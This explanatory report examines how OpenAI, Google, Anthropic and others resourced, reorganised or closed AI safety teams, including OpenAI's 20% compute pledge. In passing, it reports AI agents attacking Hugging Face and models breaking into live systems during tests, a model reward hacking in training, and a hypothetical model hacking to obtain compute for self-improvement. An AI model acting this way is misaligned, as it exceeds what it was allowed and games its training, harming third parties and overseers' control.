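Other accounts describe a shortage. A team member said that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted by OODA Loop. William Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, testified to the US Senate under his own name that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". These accounts may share sources, since the same few people could have talked to several reporters, and people who resign over a dispute tend to remember their own side of it best. But Kahn's sources spoke even though they feared losing their jobs or their shares.

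According to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. Tech Brew does not specify whether this is a share of the compute secured by July 2023 or of everything OpenAI had at the time, and those could be very different amounts. The team's share of computing power may also have been smaller than its share of chips, because older chips do less work. For example, if 2% of a company's chips are old and each does a third of the work of a new chip, they provide only about 0.7% of its computing power.

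### Resignation and dissolution

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted to fire him, then publicly regretted it when staff rebelled. Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with compute got worse after this. Another disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the start.

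Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence safely. Leike resigned the same week. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute, which made its research increasingly hard to finish. His complaint about compute was milder than the one Kahn's sources made.

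On 17 May, the day Leike posted his criticism, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its wider research (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). The company moved the team's remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups. The team had lasted ten months of its planned four years.

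Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to keep raising the standard of its safety work. They favoured rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones.

### Which work did the pledge cover?

In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman, asking first whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that it would do so over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He added that OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety work throughout the company, not for one team. The next day, in a post that NDTV reproduced, Altman promised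 at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company".

The compute OpenAI promised was not all reserved for the Superalignment team. The 2023 announcement called the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but also said that many teams would contribute, from developing methods to deploying them. Leike made the same distinction that month when he told Filan that the compute was for "this effort", then corrected himself and said it was for the effort of aligning superintelligence.

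The announcement defined the problem as getting AI systems much smarter than humans to follow human intent, and it described the team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models, misuse, bias and disinformation. It therefore does not support the claim that the pledge covered safety work in general. Leike told Filan that aligning current models had become a very large project spread across other teams, with probably more than a hundred people. If OpenAI counts that project toward the pledge, it can meet the pledge partly with compute it would have used to improve ChatGPT anyway. Compute used for safety monitoring might count as well, although monitoring is not research on superintelligence.

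The most defensible reading is that the pledge covered research on aligning superintelligence by any team at OpenAI. The refusals would then be easier to excuse if other teams had used the compute for the same problem. Neither Kwon, in his answer on the pledge, nor Altman, in his post, gave a figure for what OpenAI had spent so far. They disputed who the compute was for but did not claim that the Superalignment team had received a fifth of the compute.

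### How much compute was 20%?

The words "secured to date" made the pledge much smaller than it sounded. Let C be the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and suppose the company used that amount in the first year and three times as much in each following year. The tripling is illustrative, since OpenAI did not publish these quantities.

If OpenAI spreads 20% of C evenly over four years, the effort gets 0.05C a year. That is 5% of the company's compute in the first year but only about 0.2% in the fourth, when the company has 27C. The table compares this with other readings, using percentages of the company's compute in the given year.

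| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's compute (assumed) | C | 3C | 9C | 27C | 40C |
| 5% of C every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2C |
| 1% of C for three years, then 17% of C | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.2C |
| 20% of C every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.8C |
| 20% of each year's compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 8C |

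Under the largest reading of the promise, the team would get 40 times as much compute as under the smallest. The gap would be narrower if the company's compute grew more slowly, but it would remain. Even if that compute only doubled each year, the team's share under the even schedule would fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "compute", which can mean chips or the work that chips do. A company that sets aside a fifth of its July 2023 chips for four years gives the effort 20% of those chips' annual computing capacity each year, whereas a fixed quantity of computing equal to 20% of one year's capacity has to last all four years.

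Most people probably heard the largest version of the pledge. The senators asked about 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources" without mentioning a date. Altman's post widened the pledge's purpose and also left out "secured to date", which, taken literally, greatly increased the amount promised. Kwon's letter kept the earlier limit, referring to the resources OpenAI *had* secured.

On these numbers, the 1% to 2% that the New Yorker reported may or may not break the promise. It is far below 20% of each year's compute and below the 5% that an even schedule would give in the first year, but it fits a schedule that leaves most of the compute until the end. OpenAI could even have given the effort nothing for three years and then met the whole pledge with 0.2C, or about 0.7% of its compute in the fourth year. The four years end in July 2027, so Kahn's sources could show in May 2024 that the team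 had received very little, but not that OpenAI had missed a deadline.

There was also some case for providing the compute late. Leike's timetable put the research problems in the first two years and mostly engineering after that, and he told Filan that GPT-4 was not smart enough to help much with alignment research. The automated researcher that might have used a fifth of the chips did not exist yet. Still, the team was asking for compute in the first year and not getting it, and one of Kahn's sources said that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Since the later stages depended on that early research, compute in 2027 would have been a poor substitute for compute in the first year.

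### What the pledge left out

OpenAI never published the total compute from which the 20% would come, so outsiders could not calculate the team's share. The announcement did not specify a number of chips or whether an old chip counted as much as a new one. It also set no schedule, so managers could refuse every request in a given quarter without breaking the promise. With even a rough yearly minimum, the team could have pointed to a shortfall by the summer of 2024.

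OpenAI also made the pledge as a company, without naming anyone in the announcement who was responsible for delivering the chips. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share. The team's share therefore depended on his standing with his colleagues, much of which he lost over a weekend in November.

OpenAI also did not promise to publish what it spent. Leike accepted that the team would be publicly accountable for its research goal, but nobody accepted similar accountability for the compute. He also told Filan that the team was poorly placed to audit OpenAI's systems because it was not independent of the company. The same objection applies to OpenAI's assurance a year later that it was still keeping its compute promise.

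Finally, the pledge came with no means of enforcing it. Researchers who had joined partly for the compute could complain to the managers who had refused it, or they could resign. OpenAI's exit agreements until 2024 made it risky to criticise the company after leaving. The senators could ask questions, but OpenAI answered with its own interpretation of the pledge.

### Did the lack of compute end the team?

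The shortage did not stop the team's research altogether. In its December 2023 experiment, five months after the team began, a weaker model supervised a stronger one, which is a small version of the problem people would face with a superintelligence. The experiment addressed part of the team's original plan, which included studying how models extend human oversight to tasks that humans can't check. About 25 people were still on the team when it closed.

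Compute clearly played some part in Leike's resignation, since he cited it along with a longer-running disagreement about priorities. It explains Sutskever's departure much less well, because he had stopped working at the company after the fight over Altman, and his farewell message expressed confidence in OpenAI. In his testimony, Saunders attributed both resignations to the struggle for resources, which seems too simple.

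Instead of closing the team after the departures, OpenAI could have appointed a new leader and kept the remaining researchers together. Altman and Brockman's statement suggests that they wanted safety work to stay closer to the models under development. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company later made a similar choice about a different group. Spreading researchers among other teams can be sensible if their methods are ready to use, but it was riskier for research on systems that did not yet exist, because the new managers had more immediate uses for the same people.

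The most likely explanation is that the team lost its most influential defender, Sutskever, in November 2023, found it harder to get chips afterwards, and then lost Leike partly because of that. OpenAI's leaders, who already preferred a different kind of safety work, then had little reason to rebuild the team. But if Kahn's dissenting source is right, the team was short of compute even while Sutskever was chief scientist and a board member, and his loss of influence explains less than his colleagues thought.

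## Why are safety teams merged, moved or closed while revenue grows?

OpenAI was growing fast when it closed the Superalignment team, and has grown far more since. It expected about $3.7 billion in revenue in 2024, according to NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*. By August 2026 its annual revenue was about $40 billion, up from $24 billion at the end of 2025, according to people familiar with the matter cited in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Over those two years OpenAI closed two more teams working on the effects of advanced AI, put its safety staff under a research executive, and divided up the work of the team that assessed catastrophic risks.

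More revenue gives a company more to spend on safety, but it also makes a safety team's staff and chips more valuable elsewhere in the company. A developer with few customers gives up little revenue by lending chips to a safety team, but once customers are waiting for capacity, those chips could be earning money that day. A growing developer also releases models more often and hires senior executives who expect to run their own departments, and both give managers reasons to rearrange teams. Growing revenue also doesn't ensure a profit, and OpenAI still needed investors in 2024 because it expected to lose about $5 billion that year.

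### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving after more than six years and that OpenAI was disbanding the team. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that the team's economists would move under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other members would join other teams.

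Brundage wrote that he had accomplished what he set out to do at OpenAI, that his research would have more impact outside, and that he wanted to be less biased. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision. His job had also been shrinking. Meyer writes that Brundage once worked on safety testing methods and current AI policy, and later only on a possible superhuman AI, while OpenAI hired people with long political careers to run its policy work. Meyer suggests that losing the economists may have finally prompted him to leave. That is a guess, since Brundage's post did not mention it and he did not immediately respond to Meyer's questions.

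The team's members kept their jobs but no longer had a shared purpose. One colleague, who had worked on policy questions, including tests for dangerous capabilities, later resigned too and told staff it was hard to see a place at OpenAI to continue that kind of work.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 to February 2026, and accounts of its purpose differ. *After superalignment and AGI Readiness, OpenAI shutters the mission alignment team*, in The Indian Express, quotes an OpenAI statement calling it "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'* (Panda, 2026) describes a team formed to keep OpenAI's models safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. If OpenAI's description is right, this was barely a safety team, and its closure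 is weak evidence about how the company treats research on the dangers of AI.

OpenAI moved the team's six or seven members to other teams and called the change a routine reorganisation. Joshua Achiam, the team's head, became "chief futurist", a role studying how the world will change in response to AI. He had left the company by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

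### OpenAI puts safety under research

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, including model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities, then told colleagues that he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote to staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays a WIRED report.

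In explaining the merger, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, so safety involved "bigger coordination challenges" than ever before. He told WIRED in a statement that the merger would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

The merger also appears to have lengthened the reporting line. *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a post on Intelligibberish, a small website that relays The Information, reports that Altman had earlier handed direct oversight of safety to Chen. If that is right, the two changes put two managers between Altman and the head of safety systems within a few months. A safety lead who wants to stop a launch may now have to persuade Glaese and then Chen before the objection reaches Altman.

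*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) counts this merger as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. WIRED reported the merger on 10 July, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, on 11–13 July. The merger was therefore not a response to that attack, which was the most serious incident of that summer.

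### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and worked out how to contain them. In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. A spokesperson answered, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improving AI all reported to Jain.

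Constantin (2026) published *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, based on the Financial Times report, and added OpenAI's denial the next day. The Financial Times and OpenAI agree on more than the headlines suggested.

| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| Senior staff now handle the risks by subject, such as biology and cyber | Agreed |
| The work continues | Agreed |
| The subject leaders report to Saachi Jain | Stated by OpenAI, which had not named her in this role before |
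| The Preparedness team no longer exists | Reported by the Financial Times, denied by OpenAI |
| Size of the team and its compute, before and after | Unknown |

As of 18 August, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job, although other coverage mentioned staff cuts.

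Both accounts could be true if OpenAI and the Financial Times define a team differently. OpenAI may count any group of people who share a manager, while the Financial Times may mean a unit with its own head. Preparedness had its own head, Dylan Scandinaro, who joined from Anthropic in February to lead it. He is staying at OpenAI to work on self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Italian article based on the Financial Times report. Self-improving AI is one of the three subjects in OpenAI's statement, so he may be one of the leaders mentioned there. In its reply, OpenAI did not name anyone below Jain who is responsible for all three subjects, and Jain also runs the rest of safety.

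So Preparedness has probably lost a full-time head whose job covered every kind of catastrophic risk. Whether that amounts to disbanding it depends partly on how "disbanding" is defined. The more important questions are who now combines the findings on biology, cyber and self-improvement into one judgment before a launch, and how much time that person has to do it.

### Google moves its responsibility team

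Google, by contrast, moved a team away from research. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in late August that an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people would leave DeepMind for Google's global affairs organisation in early September. The move would bring the team closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some inside Google worried that it would reduce the team's independence and its ability to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear that the team would lose access.

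Helen King, who has led responsibility work at DeepMind, reportedly assured staff that the team would keep its headcount and compute. If Google keeps that promise, this case will be an unusually good test of how a reporting line affects a safety team, because the team's boss will change but its resources won't. But the assurance doesn't cover access, which staff were worried about. A team in another department may have to ask about a new model that a team inside DeepMind can hear about from the people training it.

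Global affairs staff have to persuade governments that Google's products are acceptable, so a report that a new model is dangerous could make their work harder. But they are not responsible for launching Gemini, which might make it easier for the responsibility team to criticise Gemini. Some of the team's work may also be about policy, which fits well in global affairs.

The transfer followed a much larger reshuffle. In early August, Google put Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, in charge of the division as senior vice-president, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). He reports directly to Google's chief executive. The aim was to turn a culture of scientific research into a business built on AI products, according to a Financial Times report cited by insider.gr's *Google*.

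The safety reports that Google publishes with its models should eventually provide evidence of how the transfer has worked. If the responsibility team has lost access, those reports may come out later or cover fewer tests. Changes in the team's headcount and compute are harder to track, because an outsider would need figures from before and after September.

### Anthropic moves engineers to security

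Managers can also use their power to reassign people in favour of safety. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also moved some researchers from training models to safeguards and security, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. The company gave up this product work while its annual revenue was reportedly growing fast, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026.

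The effort behind the move began in early April, months before Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, so it did not start as a response to that disclosure. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* also describes the move as part of an earlier security push. Anthropic's reasons at the time were that its Mythos model had become a target for well-resourced attackers and that its own use of AI agents had outgrown its controls.

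The transfer was also temporary, so it was not a lasting increase in safety staff. Anthropic set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its earlier work. This was more demanding than a fixed end date, but most teams had met the criteria by early summer.

Unusually, Anthropic's security team led the effort, and the goal took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. So for a few months, a team that protects the company could displace the work of teams that build its products. This comes from Anthropic's own account, and the company does not say who approved the arrangement or could have refused it.

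Security is also relatively easy for a company to support. Anthropic would lose its most valuable property if someone stole its models, and customers like reliable products. The transfer therefore shows that a fast-growing developer will interrupt product work to address a danger to itself. It is weaker evidence that the company would do the same for a danger mainly to people outside it.

### What changed in each case

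| Case | Headcount | Compute | Mandate | Reporting line | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Total unknown; members reassigned | Unknown | Economics kept under a new head; the rest spread among teams | Economists to Chatterji; others unknown | Unknown; the team's role was advisory |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment, February 2026 | Six or seven, reassigned | Unknown | Continues across the company, according to OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown |
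| OpenAI, safety systems, July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Kept, with an earlier role in launches promised | Jain to Glaese to Chen | Unknown |
| OpenAI, Preparedness, July–August 2026 | Unknown; no known job losses | Unknown | Kept, but divided by subject | Subject leaders to Jain | Unknown |
| Google, responsibility team, September 2026 | About 90; King promised no cut | King promised no cut | Unknown | From DeepMind to global affairs | Unknown |
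| Anthropic, security effort, from April 2026 | About 150 engineers added for a time | Unknown | Security, reliability and privacy | Unknown; the security team directed the effort | Unknown; most new product features paused |

Headcount is the easiest thing for a company to protect in a reorganisation, and none of the six cases involves a confirmed job loss. The teams' mandates and reporting lines changed much more. A company can therefore truthfully say it has kept all its safety staff, even if no one is still responsible for the work they did together.

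The last column contains no firm answer. An executive can promise a safety team a bigger role in shaping launches without giving it the power to stop one. A safety lead who attends every launch meeting from the first week can influence many small choices, but can't prevent a release if the research chief makes the decision. Early involvement would do little to make up for a veto lost in a merger, though the merger may have taken nothing away if the lead never had one.

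### Should safety staff sit inside research?

People who train models make hundreds of decisions that affect safety long before there is a finished product to test. Safety staff who work beside them can spot a problem while it is still easy to fix. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had started finding ways to earn rewards without completing its tasks, a problem known as reward hacking. The company went back to an earlier saved version and discarded three days of training. If an outside team had found the problem after the whole run, the company could have had to discard far more.

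Integration also helps when safety depends on many departments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* argues that many of its goals need large company-wide efforts. A small separate unit can recommend that engineers rebuild their training systems, but it can't rebuild them itself. Separate teams are also easier to ignore or close because fewer colleagues need them to finish their own work.

The main objection is that access doesn't help much if the people with access can't act on what they see. An automated system at Anthropic flagged faulty training environments, the practice tasks from which models learn, but the company later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms. As a result, flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The reviewers may have been overworked, because Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check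 them. Still, the problem could persist without anyone hiding anything from the safety staff. Access did less to fix it than a freeze of about a month in April, when Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments for faults and put them back only after fixing them.

*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a commentary on OpenAI's merger, argues that the number of departing safety leaders matters less than the reporting structure. Glaese is now responsible for both research and safety, and she reports to the research chief. Only one of those two jobs is easy to measure, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described. If a test needs two more weeks and a launch is due in one, she has a stake in both. She came from alignment, so she may well bring research closer to safety rather than the reverse. But OpenAI could give her job to someone with a different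 background, and the safety teams would still report to that person.

A separate team can also see how risks add up. Suppose a company will accept at most a 5% chance of serious harm from a release, and three subject leaders each find a 4% chance in their own area. Each can report that the model passes, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%. Risks can also combine in ways that no single specialist would test. For example, a model might use hacking skills to get the computing power it needs to improve itself.

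OpenAI could fairly reply that Jain sees all three subjects and can assess them together. Specialists may also judge their own areas better than generalists would. But the arrangement depends on Jain having staff to examine the combinations and being able to object to a model that every subject leader has approved. A central team would be just as powerless if managers could ignore its reports.

Moving Google's responsibility team out of DeepMind separates it from the people who build models but doesn't make it independent, because the move puts it under people who defend the company in public. The team could lose access and still be no freer to object.

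The case for integrating safety staff into research is strongest for finding and fixing faults, where speed and familiarity with the model matter most. There is a stronger case for separating the people who judge whether a model is ready for release, because their judgment is only useful if they can say no. A company can do both by placing most safety staff inside research and giving a smaller group its own reporting line for release decisions. This costs more because two sets of people need to understand the same models, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can easily afford it.

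### Budgets, the share sale and ordinary management

Lack of money does little to explain why safety teams are merged, moved or closed. OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion when it disbanded AGI Readiness, and with a new credit line it had more than $10 billion available. It offered Brundage funding, compute credits and early access to models for his work outside the company, but he hesitated because accepting might "compromise the reality and/or perception of independence." Closing Mission Alignment could not have saved much either, because OpenAI kept the team's seven people. Even if they had all left and each had cost $1 million a year, the saving would have been about 0.03% of OpenAI's annual revenue of $24 billion.

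Compute is a more plausible constraint, but there is little evidence for it. The Superalignment team's main complaint was that its requests for chips were refused, and none of the reports on these reorganisations mentions such a refusal.

OpenAI's planned share sale may help to explain the changes to Preparedness. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, the company described the changes as part of streamlining before the sale, after Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT. OpenAI also closed its Sora video app, so it was not singling out safety. But the sale could equally have been a reason to leave the team unchanged, because investors may worry about a company that appears to drop its catastrophic-risk team weeks after its agents attacked another business. The sale also can't explain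 why OpenAI closed AGI Readiness almost two years earlier.

OpenAI wanted to concentrate on core products before these sale preparations began. In December 2025, a "code red" memo from Altman redirected the company's efforts, and OpenAI wound down several projects outside language models, according to Dataconomy. Chen told the Financial Times at the time that combining research with deployment improves science by speeding up feedback. Six months later, he gave much the same reason for merging safety into research. This makes it more likely that the July merger reflected his general view of how to run a laboratory than hostility to safety. Google's transfer also came during a broad shift towards products.

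Commercial executives have also been leaving OpenAI, including its chief revenue officer, who left after less than a year, and its former chief operating officer. Still, turnover on the safety side has been heavy. Besides Heidecke and Achiam, the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July. Axios, citing WIRED, also reports that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation. A company that reshuffles everyone every few months will disrupt safety work even if nobody in charge wants to weaken it. The disruption is worse for safety than for most other work because some safety studies take longer than the time between reshuffles.

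It is hard to tell whether a departure caused a team to close or resulted from the closure. Brundage's exit and the end of his team were announced together. Heidecke left after the merger had changed his job, so his departure can't have been the merger's only cause and may not have been a cause at all. Achiam and Scandinaro were still at the company when their teams closed or changed.

OpenAI has been more willing to appoint successors to some safety leaders than to others. When Lilian Weng left safety systems in 2024, Heidecke took over, and when he left, Jain did. Preparedness also continued after OpenAI moved its head, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment got no new leaders and were closed. OpenAI needs the work of safety systems for every launch, so leaving that team without a leader would quickly cause problems outside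 it. The three closed teams worked mostly on the future or on OpenAI's purpose, and the company could release its next model without them.

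## What happens to safety work when revenue falls or a funder withdraws?

OpenAI and Google reorganised their safety teams while their revenue was growing, so their managers could choose what to change. When revenue falls, managers have to cut costs, and contracts and laws limit which ones they can cut.

### An invented budget

Suppose a developer has revenue of 100. It owes 70 for costs it can't cut quickly, such as chip leases, data centre contracts and interest, and the other 30 is discretionary spending. If revenue falls by 20%, the company still owes 70, so discretionary spending falls from 30 to 10, a cut of two thirds.

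If the company doesn't borrow or use savings, the size of the cut is

fall in discretionary spending (%) = fall in revenue (%) × revenue ÷ discretionary spending

or 20% × 100 ÷ 30, which is about 67%. The cut gets deeper as the company commits more of its revenue in advance.

| Committed costs | Discretionary spending before | After a 20% fall in revenue | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 33% |
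| 70 | 30 | 10 | 67% |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

A safety team can easily lose more than the average. Suppose the discretionary 30 includes 7 for preparing the next launch and 3 for safety research. Managers may protect the launch because they expect it to bring revenue back. If they keep all 7, only 3 is left for everything else, which used to cost 23. Cutting everything else equally, by 87%, would reduce safety research from 3 to about 0.4.

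A company can make up for some lost income with savings, loans or share sales. Frontier developers have relied on investors' money for years to spend more than they earn, so losing an investor can hurt them as much as losing customers. The two can also happen together, since investors tend to avoid companies whose sales are falling.

### Work that contracts and laws protect

Safety research is usually discretionary because no customer has ordered it. If a company stops a study of how to control future models, it doesn't break a contract or delay a product, and any harm may take years to appear. Most American employees also work without a fixed term, so a company can lay off a researcher much sooner than it can get out of a five-year chip lease.

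Laws protect some safety testing from cuts. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. A company that closed its evaluation team would struggle to comply with either law. But neither law sets a minimum budget or number of staff, so a company could comply with fewer testers who run only the tests it has promised.

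Contracts with business customers mostly protect work on security, privacy and reliability, and a developer that stopped blocking abuse of its service could lose those customers. Alignment research on future models and studies of AI's effect on society have much less protection.

Even if a developer spends less on salaries in a downturn, the safety researchers who keep their jobs might get more compute than they did in the boom. A developer that has promised to pay for chips whether or not it uses them saves nothing by leaving them idle. If customers leave, some of those chips become free, though safety researchers would have to compete for them with colleagues doing capability research.

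### The cuts of 2022–2023

Technology companies cut many jobs in 2022 and 2023, after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Twitter, Microsoft and Meta closed or broke up teams that studied the ethics of their products. They earned most of their money from advertising, software and cloud services, so these cases are only a rough guide to what would happen to safety teams in a downturn at a company that sells AI.

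Twitter's finances came closest to those in the invented budget, because its committed costs rose as its revenue fell. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 in a deal that left it with about $13 billion of debt, and advertisers soon began to leave. In early November Musk dismissed about half of the roughly 7,500 employees, saying that Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. The cuts effectively ended a small team called Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability, which had published evidence of bias in Twitter's image-cropping software. CNBC reported in May 2023 that all but one of the team's members had lost their jobs.

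The November layoffs took about 15% of Twitter's trust and safety department, which enforced the platform's rules, compared with about 50% of the company, according to Yoel Roth, then the department's head. But the number of trust and safety engineers fell from 279 to 55 between October 2022 and May 2023, a fall of 80%, according to figures published in 2024 by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Trust and safety staff as a whole, including contractors, fell by about 30%. Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that Twitter's workforce had shrunk from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, also a fall of about 80%. The company therefore cut its safety engineers about as much as its workforce overall, and cut the ethics team more.

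Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had about 30 people in 2020, that a reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to about seven, and that Microsoft then eliminated it. In January 2023 the company had announced 10,000 layoffs, a little under 5% of its workforce. Microsoft therefore cut a far larger share of the team than of its whole workforce, although it moved most of the team's original members to other jobs. It also kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the company's rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI overall.

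Microsoft's revenue was still rising, so falling revenue can't explain the closure. Platformer reported that an executive told the team at a meeting that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly.

Meta closed two teams, one after its revenue had fallen and the other while it was growing. Its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who looked for possible harms in new products, ended in September 2022, according to The Wall Street Journal. Meta had just reported its first fall in quarterly revenue, of about 1%. The Responsible AI team lasted until November 2023, when The Information reported that Meta was moving most of its members to generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Business Insider had already reported that layoffs had made the team much smaller. Meta's quarterly revenue was by then 23% higher than a year earlier.

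| Team | Before | After | Change in the company's workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, machine learning ethics | Not published | One person | About −50% in November 2022; about −80% by April 2023 |
| Twitter, trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 (−80%) | About −80% by April 2023 |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | About 30 in 2020; about seven from October 2022 | None | Slightly under −5% announced |
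| Meta, Responsible Innovation | About two dozen | None | −13% announced two months later |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Not published | None; members reassigned | About −24% in the year to September 2023 |

The companies cut their small ethics teams more than the rest of their staff, but only two of the closures, at Twitter and at Meta in 2022, coincided with falling revenue. The sample is also biased, because safety teams that survive layoffs rarely make the news. There is stronger evidence that cuts depend on the kind of work a team does. For example, Twitter initially spared the staff who removed abusive posts, which advertisers noticed every day, but kept almost nobody to study whether its algorithms were fair.

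### OpenAI loses a donor

A donor can withdraw over a single disagreement, even when the organisation is doing well. Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, with pledges of $1 billion. OpenAI's March 2024 post *OpenAI and Elon Musk* includes an email in which Musk offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide. According to the post, he ultimately gave less than $45 million, while others gave more than $90 million.

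By 2017, OpenAI's leaders thought they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for compute, and they discussed with Musk adding a for-profit company. OpenAI says he wanted majority ownership, control of the board and the job of chief executive, and that he withheld funding during the talks. Reid Hoffman, another donor, covered salaries and operating costs. Musk left the board in February 2018, which OpenAI said at the time would avoid a conflict with Tesla's AI work. Musk disputes much of OpenAI's account and has sued the company, arguing that it betrayed its charitable purpose.

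In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. These investors replaced a donor who had wanted control, and OpenAI would need to sell products to give them the return they wanted.

Musk's departure probably hastened this change more than it caused it, because OpenAI had discussed a for-profit company before he left and no donor was likely to provide billions every year. He had also given no more than about a third of the donations. OpenAI depended on him mainly for money he had not yet given, so this dependence did not appear in its accounts.

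### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon, a customer of Anthropic, penalised the company because its contracts banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The dates here come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that summarises the court's opinion. In January, Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the 27th to accept it, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a significant risk to the department's supply chain, and on 6 March the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

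The Pentagon could have just stopped buying Claude. Labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk went further, because it also stops other companies from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the label does not cover the rest of the federal government.

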